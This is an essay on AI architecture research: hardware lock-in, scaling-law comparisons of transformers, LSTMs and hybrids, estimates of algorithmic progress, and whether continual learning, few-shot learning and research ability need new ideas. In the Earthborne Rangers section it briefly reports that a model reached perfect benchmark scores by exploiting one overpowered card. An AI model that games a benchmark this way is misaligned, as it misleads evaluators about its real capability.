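Hardware can make a better idea look worse. A new architecture might need half as many arithmetic operations as a transformer for the same accuracy, but run at a fifth of the speed because nobody has written fast software for it. Training would then take two and a half times as long, and a laboratory that compares training times would drop the idea. Hooker gives the real example of capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialized chips that most researchers had by then. Chipmakers had little reason to help. In 2020 a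 new chip cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop, so they designed for models that already sold.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies this to the transformer, whose attention and feed-forward steps are both large, regular matrix operations of the kind GPUs do best. Such a model attracts larger versions, better tools and more investment, which improve it further, until its dominance looks inevitable. The paper adds that none of this proves the alternatives are better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that text diffusion models may lose out for this reason. They seem a poor example, because they can use an ordinary transformer and they generate text in parallel, which suits a GPU well. Designs that a GPU handles badly, such as networks in which only a few scattered units are active at a time, are better examples.

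Economists have described the same feedback in other industries. In 1975 James Utterback and William Abernathy introduced the term "dominant design" for the set of features that an industry settles on and competitors must then match. Brian Arthur later showed how a market can settle on the worse option. Suppose design A is worth 10 to a user and design B is worth 12, and each earlier user of a design adds 1 to its value through better tools and shared experience. If the first three users happen to pick A, it is worth 13 to the fourth, compared with 12 for B. The fourth user picks A too, and the gap widens from there, even though B would have been better for everyone if it had the same number of users.

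How much of this applies to language models is disputed. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) describes a risk of lock-in but also says that rapid technical progress prevents any stable dominance. The recent record supports the second point, at least inside the layers. Using full attention in every layer was common among the largest open models, and within a year none of them did. Developers train new models often, so they have many more chances to switch designs than typists had to give up the QWERTY keyboard. But the recurrent and sparse layers they adopted run on the same chips and fit into the same stack of layers. Switching to a design that needed different chips or a different training method would cost much more.

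Llion Jones, the transformer co-inventor at Sakana AI, thinks the transformer's success has trapped researchers. He says in *The Post-Transformer Era* that they are in a "local minimum," where every small step makes things worse although something better lies farther off. He adds that "it's too easy for people to sweep these problems under the carpet," referring to the models' remaining faults. *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (Stellar Moments, 2026) reports that Jones told an audience in Munich in January 2026 that the transformer had been more a feat of engineering than an architectural breakthrough, and that real breakthroughs will take research without a plan.

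In September 2026, Sakana AI announced a group for such research. It warns that the first step away from the current paradigm may well look like a step backward. One of its projects trains networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, using only local updates, as the brain is thought to do. In another, it worked with NVIDIA on software that lets GPUs run networks in which most units are inactive faster and with less memory and energy. The second project confirms that existing tools had put such networks at a disadvantage, but it also shows that software can remove part of that disadvantage without a new chip.

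### The reply that rivals had their chance

Defenders of the transformer answer that developers did try the alternatives, and that these scaled worse. When the transformer appeared in 2017, LSTMs had years of tuning, software and habit behind them, but it still displaced them. When OpenAI researchers compared the two in 2020, LSTMs kept up on the first words of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more earlier text to use. But the transformer also suited the hardware better, because its training runs in parallel and an LSTM's does not. Its success shows that a better design can replace an established one when it suits the chips, but not whether it can do so when it suits them poorly.

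The hybrids provide better evidence. Alibaba, Moonshot and NVIDIA all have large models that consist mostly of recurrent layers, and all would save money by removing the remaining attention layers. Yet each kept attention in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the layers, so habit is probably not the reason. The similar proportions are harder to interpret, because about a quarter may be the best share or the companies may have read each other's reports.

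Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, defended it against Jones in a May 2026 debate entitled "Transformer vs Post-Transformer," though their views are closer than their opposing sides suggest. In *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, a 2026 interview with Unsupervised Learning, Kaiser reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex has made his research ten times as productive. He strongly believes that the current approach has come far, but he is unsure whether transformers can generalize as people do. Someone can think the transformer fairly beat everything else people tried and still doubt that it is enough for AGI.

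Investors also fund alternatives to transformers. MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs* (2026) features Pathway, whose chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, wants to move beyond models bound to text. LeCun's AMI Labs also has wealthy backers. But these investments are small compared with what the leading laboratories spend, and nearly all of them came after the transformer had become dominant.

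### Would someone have found a better paradigm already?

A more general argument, which doesn't depend on the history of particular rivals, is that AI is worth so much money, and so many clever people work on it, that someone would already have found a far better paradigm if one existed.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to come from a different, more brain-like paradigm, has collected counterexamples. People had wheels and suitcases long before they combined them. Baseball players did not widely adopt the "torpedo" bat, whose thickest part is closer to the hands, until 2025. Bitcoin could have appeared years earlier. Byrnes also includes nuclear chain reactions, but hesitantly, because they had to wait for advances in physics. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies with extreme profit potential.

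One objection is that hardly anyone was looking for a better suitcase, whereas AI companies spend billions. This holds for the luggage and probably for the bat. It is weaker against the chain reaction, since money could not have produced one before physicists understood the nucleus, and AI may also be waiting for some piece of understanding. Hooker's history contains a better counterexample, from AI itself. Researchers had most of the parts of deep learning by 1989, but most of the field preferred other approaches for many years, and the better paradigm did not help much until the hardware improved.

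Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which was then unsolved and carried a $1 million prize. He argued that a problem can go unsolved for that long and still have a simple answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search toward a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages.

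This partly supports Byrnes. Mathematicians had searched for 167 years, with fame and money on offer, and had missed a proof that existed. But that proof is far from simple, so it is not an example of a short answer that everyone overlooked, though a shorter proof may still turn up. If AI can find what generations of experts could not, then human researchers' failure to find a better paradigm is weaker evidence that none exists, and anyone who believes one does should expect it to be found sooner.

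Some critics of Byrnes accept that a better paradigm may exist, but expect a weak version to come first and developers to combine it with language models. The new paradigm would then arrive as a series of improvements, which would give us warning. Byrnes replies that the weak versions may do nothing that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone would notice them until the work was almost finished. Similarly, an engineer who copies a steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Both patterns occur in the history of technology, and which one to expect depends on whether the missing piece is useful on its own.

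The argument from silence can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the probability we gave to a much better paradigm before looking at the search, and *d* the probability that the search so far would have found it if it existed. After the search has found nothing, the probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the probability starts at 50%, a failed search that had a 90% chance of success lowers it to about 9%, while one that had a 20% chance lowers it only to 44%. The size of the drop depends on that chance of success, *d*, which in turn depends on where people looked. Ten thousand researchers adjusting transformers on the same chips explore much less of the design space than their number suggests, so anyone who attributes the similarity of today's models to copying and shared hardware should use a low *d*. It will rise if Sakana AI, AMI Labs, Pathway and similar groups search elsewhere for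 several years, with substantial funding and help from AI systems, and find nothing.

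## How much the choice of architecture changes performance

If all plausible architectures performed about equally well, it would hardly matter which one developers had settled on, or why. But if an untried architecture could match today's models with a thousandth of the computation, missing it would make any forecast of when AGI arrives and who can afford it unreliable. Experiments have shown fairly well how much performance varies among designs close to the transformer, but hardly at all for other designs.

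### What a fair comparison needs

Released models are poor evidence of how much architecture matters. If one company's model beats another's, the cause may be the architecture, the training text, the settings or the budget. A fair test trains both architectures on the same text, split into the same tokens, counts the operations each one uses, and tunes the settings of each separately.

Tuning can affect a model's performance as much as its architecture does. The usual measure of error is loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained a small LSTM with and without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and that earlier LSTM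 research had recommended. The loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. According to their fitted curve, an LSTM would otherwise need about eight times as much computation to improve that much. The transformer's whole lead over the LSTM at about that scale was also eightfold, so a comparison that kept dropout could have made the lead look far larger than it was.

Tests at a single size can mislead too, because one design may improve faster than another as both grow. Researchers therefore train each design at several sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size, data or training compute.

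### Compute-equivalent gain

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old design needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3.

This factor need not be the same at every scale. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and experiments find that the part above the floor falls as a power of training compute. For the old design, trained with compute *C*, that part is *A*·*C*^(−α). For the new one, trained with *C*′, it is *A*′·*C*′^(−α′). The exponents α and α′ set how fast each design improves. The two perform equally well when

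*A*·*C*^(−α) = *A*′·*C*′^(−α′)

Solving for *C*′ gives the compute that the new design needs:

*C*′ = (*A*′/*A*)^(1/α′) · *C*^(α/α′)

The gain is *C*/*C*′, which is

*G* = (*A*/*A*′)^(1/α′) · *C*^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is a constant. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

If α = 0.06 and α′ = 0.08, the exponent of *C* is 1 − 0.06/0.08 = 0.25, so each 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. A gain of 2 at 10¹⁶ operations becomes 20 at 10²⁰ and 200 at 10²⁴, even though neither design has changed.

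Here *C* is the old design's compute budget. People often quote the gain at the new design's budget instead, which grows faster, as *C*′^(α′/α − 1). In the example, the new design can match an old model trained with 10²⁰ operations using a twentieth of the compute, but the old design would need 54 times the compute to match a new model trained with 10²⁰ operations. Anyone who quotes a gain should therefore say which design's budget they used.

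Real exponents are about this small, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With an exponent of 0.093, cutting the loss above the floor by 1% takes about 11% more compute, and cutting it by 10% takes about three times as much. Two architectures whose curves nearly coincide on a chart can still need noticeably different amounts of compute to reach the same loss.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

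In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
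| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalization before each step | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embedding | Fixed wave patterns for position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU (a function inside the feed-forward network) | GeLU | 1.17 |
| One schedule for the learning rate | Another | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four parts at once. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the gain estimated from fitted curves was 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run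 worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore measures the effect of the mismatch along with that of the part itself. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, though. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives gains of 2.7 for the four parts and 5.9 for the whole step.

Next, the group trained all three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The scaling exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The refinements since 2017 had hardly changed how fast transformers improve with scale, but the gap between transformer and LSTM widened from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a loss of 4.4.

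Another change also became more valuable with scale, and it belongs to the training recipe. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model or use more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, with a model called Chinchilla, showed that size and text should grow about equally. Given 100 times the budget, Kaplan's rule calls for about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text, and Chinchilla's for ten times each. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction gains nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. (The formula assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody knows.)

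The accounts are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Because the factors multiply, the shares are calculated with logarithms, so a factor of 352 out of a total of 3,360 has a share of ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 72%.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
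| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360** | **100%** |

So a single change of architecture accounts for most of the progress the group could explain, and a correction to the recipe accounts for most of the rest. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times their total.

The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to models thousands of times larger. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were up to a quarter larger or smaller, with the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. It also depends on which model's budget is used. The first two rows together come to about 1,300 at the transformer's budget, but the same curves give only about 220 at the LSTM's. The LSTM may also have done better with different settings, since the group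 found very little published work on how to scale one. On the other hand, the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably favored the LSTM, since LSTMs fall behind mainly on later words.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts much of this. He agrees that scale explains part of what his own estimate had attributed to new algorithms, but he calls an extrapolation across five powers of ten heroic. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated their case. They took a constant gain of 2 for mixture of experts from earlier research without testing it. Two other studies that Forethought cites found that the gain rises with scale, but one put it at 7 for 10²² operations and the other at 20 for 10²⁰. They can't both be right about the size, but if either is right that the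 gain rises, at least one change to the transformer since 2017 has altered how it scales.

### Designs close to the transformer

Today's open models differ most in how they avoid the computation that full attention requires, and several groups have compared the options under controlled conditions. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested seven designs. One used full attention in every layer. In the other six, every second layer used a mechanism that needs less computation, either a sliding window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens or one of three recurrent mechanisms. The group trained each design at four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters (not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers), on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. When they projected the fitted loss curves to 480 million parameters, the seven curves were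 nearly identical.

On long documents, the hybrid with the widest window was clearly the worst early in training. With more training the gaps shrank, and all six hybrids approached the level of full attention. This seems to be because all seven designs contain full-attention layers, which handle nearly all of the information from distant text. When Qiao and colleagues limited those layers to about 2,048 tokens, the error on long documents rose sharply, while the same limit on the layers that use less compute barely changed it. A wide window apparently delays learning because it already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next word, so training does little to make the full-attention layers use more distant text.

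So the similar results come partly from a shared component, full attention. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models with less of it. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, using six recurrent mechanisms. They tested each mechanism alone and in hybrids with 3 to 24 recurrent layers per full-attention layer. At the larger size, average scores on ordinary language tests mostly stayed between 0.55 and 0.57, whatever the ratio, and the plain transformer scored 0.548. But on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, models without full attention scored roughly 0.1 to 0.35, compared with 0.42 for the transformer. Most designs needed full attention in about a quarter of their layers to match the transformer.

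Wang and colleagues also found that the best mechanism on its own was not always the best in a hybrid. At 340 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet performed best on its own, but HGRN-2, an older design, overtook it when both were combined with some full attention. At 1.3 billion parameters, the two tied. Developers therefore can't find the best combination by testing the parts separately, so the search takes more compute.

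Two other groups found that hybrids beat full attention. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, fitted loss against training compute while designing their Ring-linear models, which have 16 and 104 billion parameters. The hybrids did consistently better, and at large budgets even seven recurrent layers for each full-attention layer worked well. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a hybrid with Olmo 3, an open transformer, and finds that it learned more efficiently in pretraining and did better on later tests, including those with long texts. The paper's proposed explanation is that hybrids can represent some artificial tasks that neither attention nor recurrence can represent alone.

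These results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups held different things equal. Qiao and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Han and colleagues compared models at the same compute, which favors hybrids because some of their layers need less of it. The effect is probably small, since Han and colleagues say that linear attention (their recurrent mechanism) saves much compute only beyond about 8,000 tokens and that most pretraining uses shorter passages. But a small difference in loss can equal the effect of a lot more compute. Han and colleagues cut the loss by about 0.04 just by changing how quickly different parts of the recurrent memory fade. If a model's loss is 0.4 above the floor, that removes a tenth of the gap, which would otherwise take about twice the compute, given the exponent of 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.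 So hybrids could have a real advantage even though the curves overlap on Qiao and colleagues' chart.

Results for one mechanism, a recurrent memory that fades at a fixed rate, show how much the details matter. It recalled almost nothing in Wang and colleagues' hybrids. It ended up level with the others in Qiao and colleagues' experiments, but half the layers in those models used full attention, and the models were trained longer for their size. Han and colleagues chose it for their released models after tuning the fading rates. They were also developing a product, which gave them more reason to tune the hybrid than its rival.

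Models with similar loss can also differ in ways that users would notice. When Qiao and colleagues removed position encoding from the full-attention layers of one hybrid, as Moonshot did throughout Kimi K3, its loss hardly changed. But at 220 million total parameters, its RULER score rose from 35 to 45, while a model with full attention throughout scored 25. At 660 million, the hybrid scored 46 with position encoding and 53 without it, and the full-attention model scored 47. The differences shrank with size, as they had with more training, but nobody has published such a comparison at the size of a frontier model.

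### What "algorithmic progress" consists of

The small gains from changing parts of the transformer seem hard to reconcile with reports of very fast algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that such progress cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold each year. Over seven years that would be a factor of 16,000. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the label covers five different things:

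- better learning algorithms, including architectures and optimizers
- methods that make long contexts affordable
- software tuned to particular chips
- better training data, including distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of a stronger one
- new kinds of training and use, such as reasoning and tools, which efficiency figures don't capture well.

Byrnes estimates that the first of these, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, has produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Mixture of experts accounts for a factor of 2 to 3, the parts that Gundlach and colleagues tested for less than 1.5, and newer methods for perhaps another 2.

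As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold drop. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuned software for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. The split is a guess, but it shows that a large fall in cost doesn't require large improvements in architecture.

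He also suspects that figures like Amodei's count some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and usage drops to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. The company then writes better software that restores usage to 60%. It may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while a forecaster counts the new chips as if usage had never dropped. Multiplying the two counts the same improvement twice. Figures from a commenter on Byrnes's essay fit this explanation. Large training runs used between 30% and 55% of chip capacity from 2019 to 2025, with no steady rise.

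The same commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, and listed 15 others that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used for their models. One, the Muon optimizer, might double efficiency by itself. After such comments, Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10. Others objected that small experiments can miss gains that appear only at scale. The LSTM comparison makes that objection hard to dismiss.

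The commenter also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the data could explain the result equally well. Public comparisons of finished models can't settle such cases, partly because companies differ in efficiency for reasons they keep private.

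An experiment that varied data and model separately supports Byrnes on this point. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests, the gain from using the newest text instead of the oldest was a factor of 12.0, while the gain from using the newest model recipe was only 3.7. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* had already argued that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all progress that compute does not explain.

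Patel and Han's factors do not multiply either. Changing both text and recipe gave a measured gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, while multiplying the separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. They also warn that carefully selecting text may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They doubt that efficiency is the right way to judge model research, since much of it kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory. A change that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations possible may show no gain at 10¹⁹.

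People who count more of the five categories get much higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 by benchmark scores, includes training after pretraining, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Ho's best guess, also counting all training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. These figures are compatible with 30% a year from learning algorithms, since reasoning training and distillation can improve benchmark scores enormously while the architecture stays the same. So if progress continues at MIRI's rate, we will learn little from it about whether the transformer is close to the best available architecture.

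### How far the flat region extends

Small changes to the transformer seem to make fairly little difference to performance. Developers can exchange one kind of attention for another, move the normalization or change the position encoding, and the compute needed for a given loss usually changes by less than a factor of two. Mixture of experts may be an exception, and long-text recall certainly depends on keeping some full attention. The small differences partly support the first step of the argument for AGI, because forecasters needn't know which of several similar designs developers will choose if they all work about equally well.

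But researchers have found this flatness only among the designs they have tried. All seven of Qiao and colleagues' designs learn to predict the next token by gradient descent, and all keep full attention in at least half of their layers. Their similar scores are therefore little evidence of how a very different design would perform. The largest improvement in the record came with the move from the LSTM to the transformer, even though the two are fairly similar, since both are neural networks that learn to predict the next word by gradient descent.

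The transformer's lead was also much smaller at small scale, and a future design might even start out behind. In the earlier example, with exponents of 0.06 and 0.08, suppose the new design needs twice as much compute to match an old-design model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, a gain of one half. It would need equal compute to match one trained with 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, a fifth as much at 10²⁰ and a fiftieth as much at 10²⁴. A laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁶ would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility and suggest that future progress may depend more on finding new architectures than on refining existing ones.

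Forethought is more hopeful about the search for better designs, because a design that improves faster with scale becomes easier to notice as budgets grow. At today's budgets, for example, even a badly built transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM. Developers are therefore less likely to have overlooked a faster-improving design among those they have already trained at large scale. This reasoning doesn't apply to designs that nobody has trained beyond a few million parameters, because a developer will rarely pay for a large run after a disappointing small one. Researchers who work on such designs could help by publishing the fitted scaling exponent along with the score, since a design that loses to the transformer at every size they can afford may still be improving faster.

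## Whether the known components are enough for AGI

Controlled comparisons of architectures measure how well a design does what today's models already do, which is mostly to predict text. Step 4 of the argument, that AGI needs no further major idea, also covers what today's models do badly or can't do. Many researchers believe at least one ability needs an idea nobody has had yet, though they disagree about which one.

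### How to test a claim that something is missing

A fault in current models doesn't show that an idea is missing, because developers may be able to fix it with parts they already have. Anyone who claims that they can't should state four things:

1. the ability, described so that other people can recognize it
2. a test of it that people pass
3. the reason why known components can't supply it, in any combination
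4. a result that would refute the claim.

LeCun came close to doing this in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that language models, however large, would not learn from text that pushing a table also moves the things on it, because this is too obvious for anyone to write down. About a year later, ChatGPT could answer questions about such situations. That refuted LeCun's reason, since a model evidently can work out some unwritten facts from written ones, but it did not show that language models understand physics as well as people do.

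The reason is the hardest of the four to supply. Known components include everything researchers have published, and most published methods never get a full-scale trial. So a test failure by today's best model is evidence against the known components only to the extent that people have seriously tried to pass the test with them.

Here is how the claim might look for three abilities that skeptics often name.

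| Ability | Test | Why known components might not supply it | Result that would refute the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continual learning: lasting learning from experience after deployment, without a separate retraining by the developer | Give people and a model the same unfamiliar job for several months, then test them on it and on their older skills | Notes fill up, and changing the weights damages older skills | A system built from published parts improves for as long as the people do and keeps its older skills |
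| Learning from few examples | Give people and a model the same small amount of material on a subject that the training data did not cover | Gradient descent needs many examples of whatever it stores | The system reaches a typical person's skill from the same material |
| Original, open-ended research | Give a model the broad question behind an unpublished paper and let experts grade the result | Training works best where software can check the answer, and no software can check whether a question was worth asking | Experts in many fields rate the system's work as highly as a competent researcher's |

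### Continual learning

Users can teach a deployed model something by putting it in the text the model reads. The model can use the information at once, without any change to its weights. But the space is limited, so in a long job the harness has to summarize older text, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

The developer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. This changes the weights, so what the model learns lasts, but it can destroy older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose an old task works best when a certain weight is 2 and a new task works best when it is 4. Training on the new task alone moves the weight to 4, because no examples of the old task counter the change. If the developer mixes in an equal number of old examples, the weight settles at about 3, which suits neither task. In a large network, training can adjust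 many other weights too and can usually find values that work for both tasks. But mixing in old examples means the developer has to keep them and train on them again with every update.

Jerry Tworek thinks neither method will be enough. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how he changed his mind. At OpenAI he had believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. The models' test scores then rose much faster than their reliability in ordinary use. Tworek thinks this happened because researchers train a model on tasks they have defined and then test it on similar ones, while users bring vague problems in unexpected combinations. When the model fails, people in the laboratory do most of the learning, by collecting examples and retraining it.

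He left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. They want to build the ability to learn into the architecture, through meta-learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a fixed rule changes the weights *w*:

*w*_new = *w* − η*g*

Here *g* is the direction in which the error on the new example rises fastest, and η is the step size. In meta-learning, the rule itself has adjustable numbers, θ:

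*w*_new = *w* + *U*_θ(*w*, *e*)

The update *U* depends on the current weights and the new experience *e*. Before deployment, training adjusts θ so that after many such updates the system does well on new tasks and still does well on old ones. Researchers have studied meta-learning since the 1980s, and the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 already do something like it on a small scale. They learn during training how strongly to correct their memory, but that memory starts empty with each new text.

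Core Automation would therefore be extending a known idea, and Tworek and Anil don't insist on abandoning the transformer. Whether their work would count as a "major idea" depends on how much they have to invent to make it stable. There is little to judge so far. Sacra, an investment research firm, found no public product in May 2026. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million.

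Epoch AI, a research group, has measured how far a model can get with notes alone. Its test uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game in which a player can reach up to 21 objectives. The model usually plays ten games and keeps notes, and only the last two games count. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models did not improve at all, even over 30 games. An expert reached 20 objectives, and the models stayed far below that. The models tried few of the possible decks and wasted cards. An expert lost about 0.6 cards per round to "fatigue," the game's version of damage, compared with 2.1 for the two better models and 3.5 for random play. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad notes were only part of the problem.

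Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score after none. The difference was zero or negative in July, but by October it was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting and 2 to 3 for other leading models. Frontier models now score above the median of the people Epoch tested. Epoch found that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch has since banned the card, although its best human player had used it too.

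This is good evidence that developers can improve learning through notes without a publicly known change of paradigm. But ten games take a person only 20 to 40 hours, and continual learning is about whether learning continues beyond that. Epoch also tried runs of 18 games, found that the extra practice added little, and stopped them in September. Nobody has published longer runs with the newest models, so we don't know whether those models would keep improving or level off.

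Another answer to Tworek is that it doesn't matter whether the model or the laboratory does the learning. If AI systems can collect the data, build the practice environments and retrain the model by themselves, then the system as a whole learns new work. Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects a brain-like paradigm, replies with the example of running a restaurant. To learn this, the system might need emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, or a simulated restaurant to practice in. Either could be slow or impossible to obtain, and a human owner can learn without them. The disagreement is partly about how much time and data retraining requires, so it would shrink if automated retraining became fast and could work from the records of a single restaurant.

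### Learning from few examples

By one common estimate, a 13-year-old has come across fewer than 100 million words. Soofi S, the German-English model, was trained on 26.7 trillion tokens, roughly 200,000 times as much text. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, that current systems learn extremely slowly, and that scale won't fix this. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. That estimate also depends on nobody finding a faster way to learn in the next six years, which slow learning in today's systems can't establish.

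The comparison with a child also mixes two kinds of learning. Pretraining a model takes enormous amounts of text, but a pretrained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. People don't start from nothing either, since evolution shaped the brain they are born with. It would be fairer to give a trained model and an adult the same new problem.

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed such a test. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet expected ordinary deep learning to do badly at this, and proposed combining it with program synthesis, which searches for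 a short program that reproduces the examples. The search is difficult because the number of programs grows so quickly with their length. With 20 operations, there are 3.2 million programs of five steps and about 10 trillion of ten steps. A neural network can narrow the search by predicting which programs are worth trying, and Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach.

Language models have since caught up with successive versions of the test. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reported that leading models had nearly reached human scores on the first version, though with 20 to 40 times the human effort. It also reported that they had done much worse on the second and third. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on the third version, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions.

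MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran under less favorable conditions, so the improvement from model to model is smaller than the chart shows. This hardly affects the claim that something is missing, because an adapter that preserves reasoning is a known component. MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, sees a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

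Chollet wrote in late 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That claim is clear enough to be refuted, and it is fair for him to keep looking for such tasks. But language models can now pass this particular kind of test, so anyone who claimed they couldn't was wrong. *The ARC of Progress* adds that the best solvers combine learned knowledge with explicit composition and search, so Chollet may have been right about the components, even if a language model turned out to be a good system to build them into.

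Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the startup Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalize far worse than people. ARC scores don't resolve this related complaint. He compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. More reinforcement learning on more tasks makes models resemble the first student even more.

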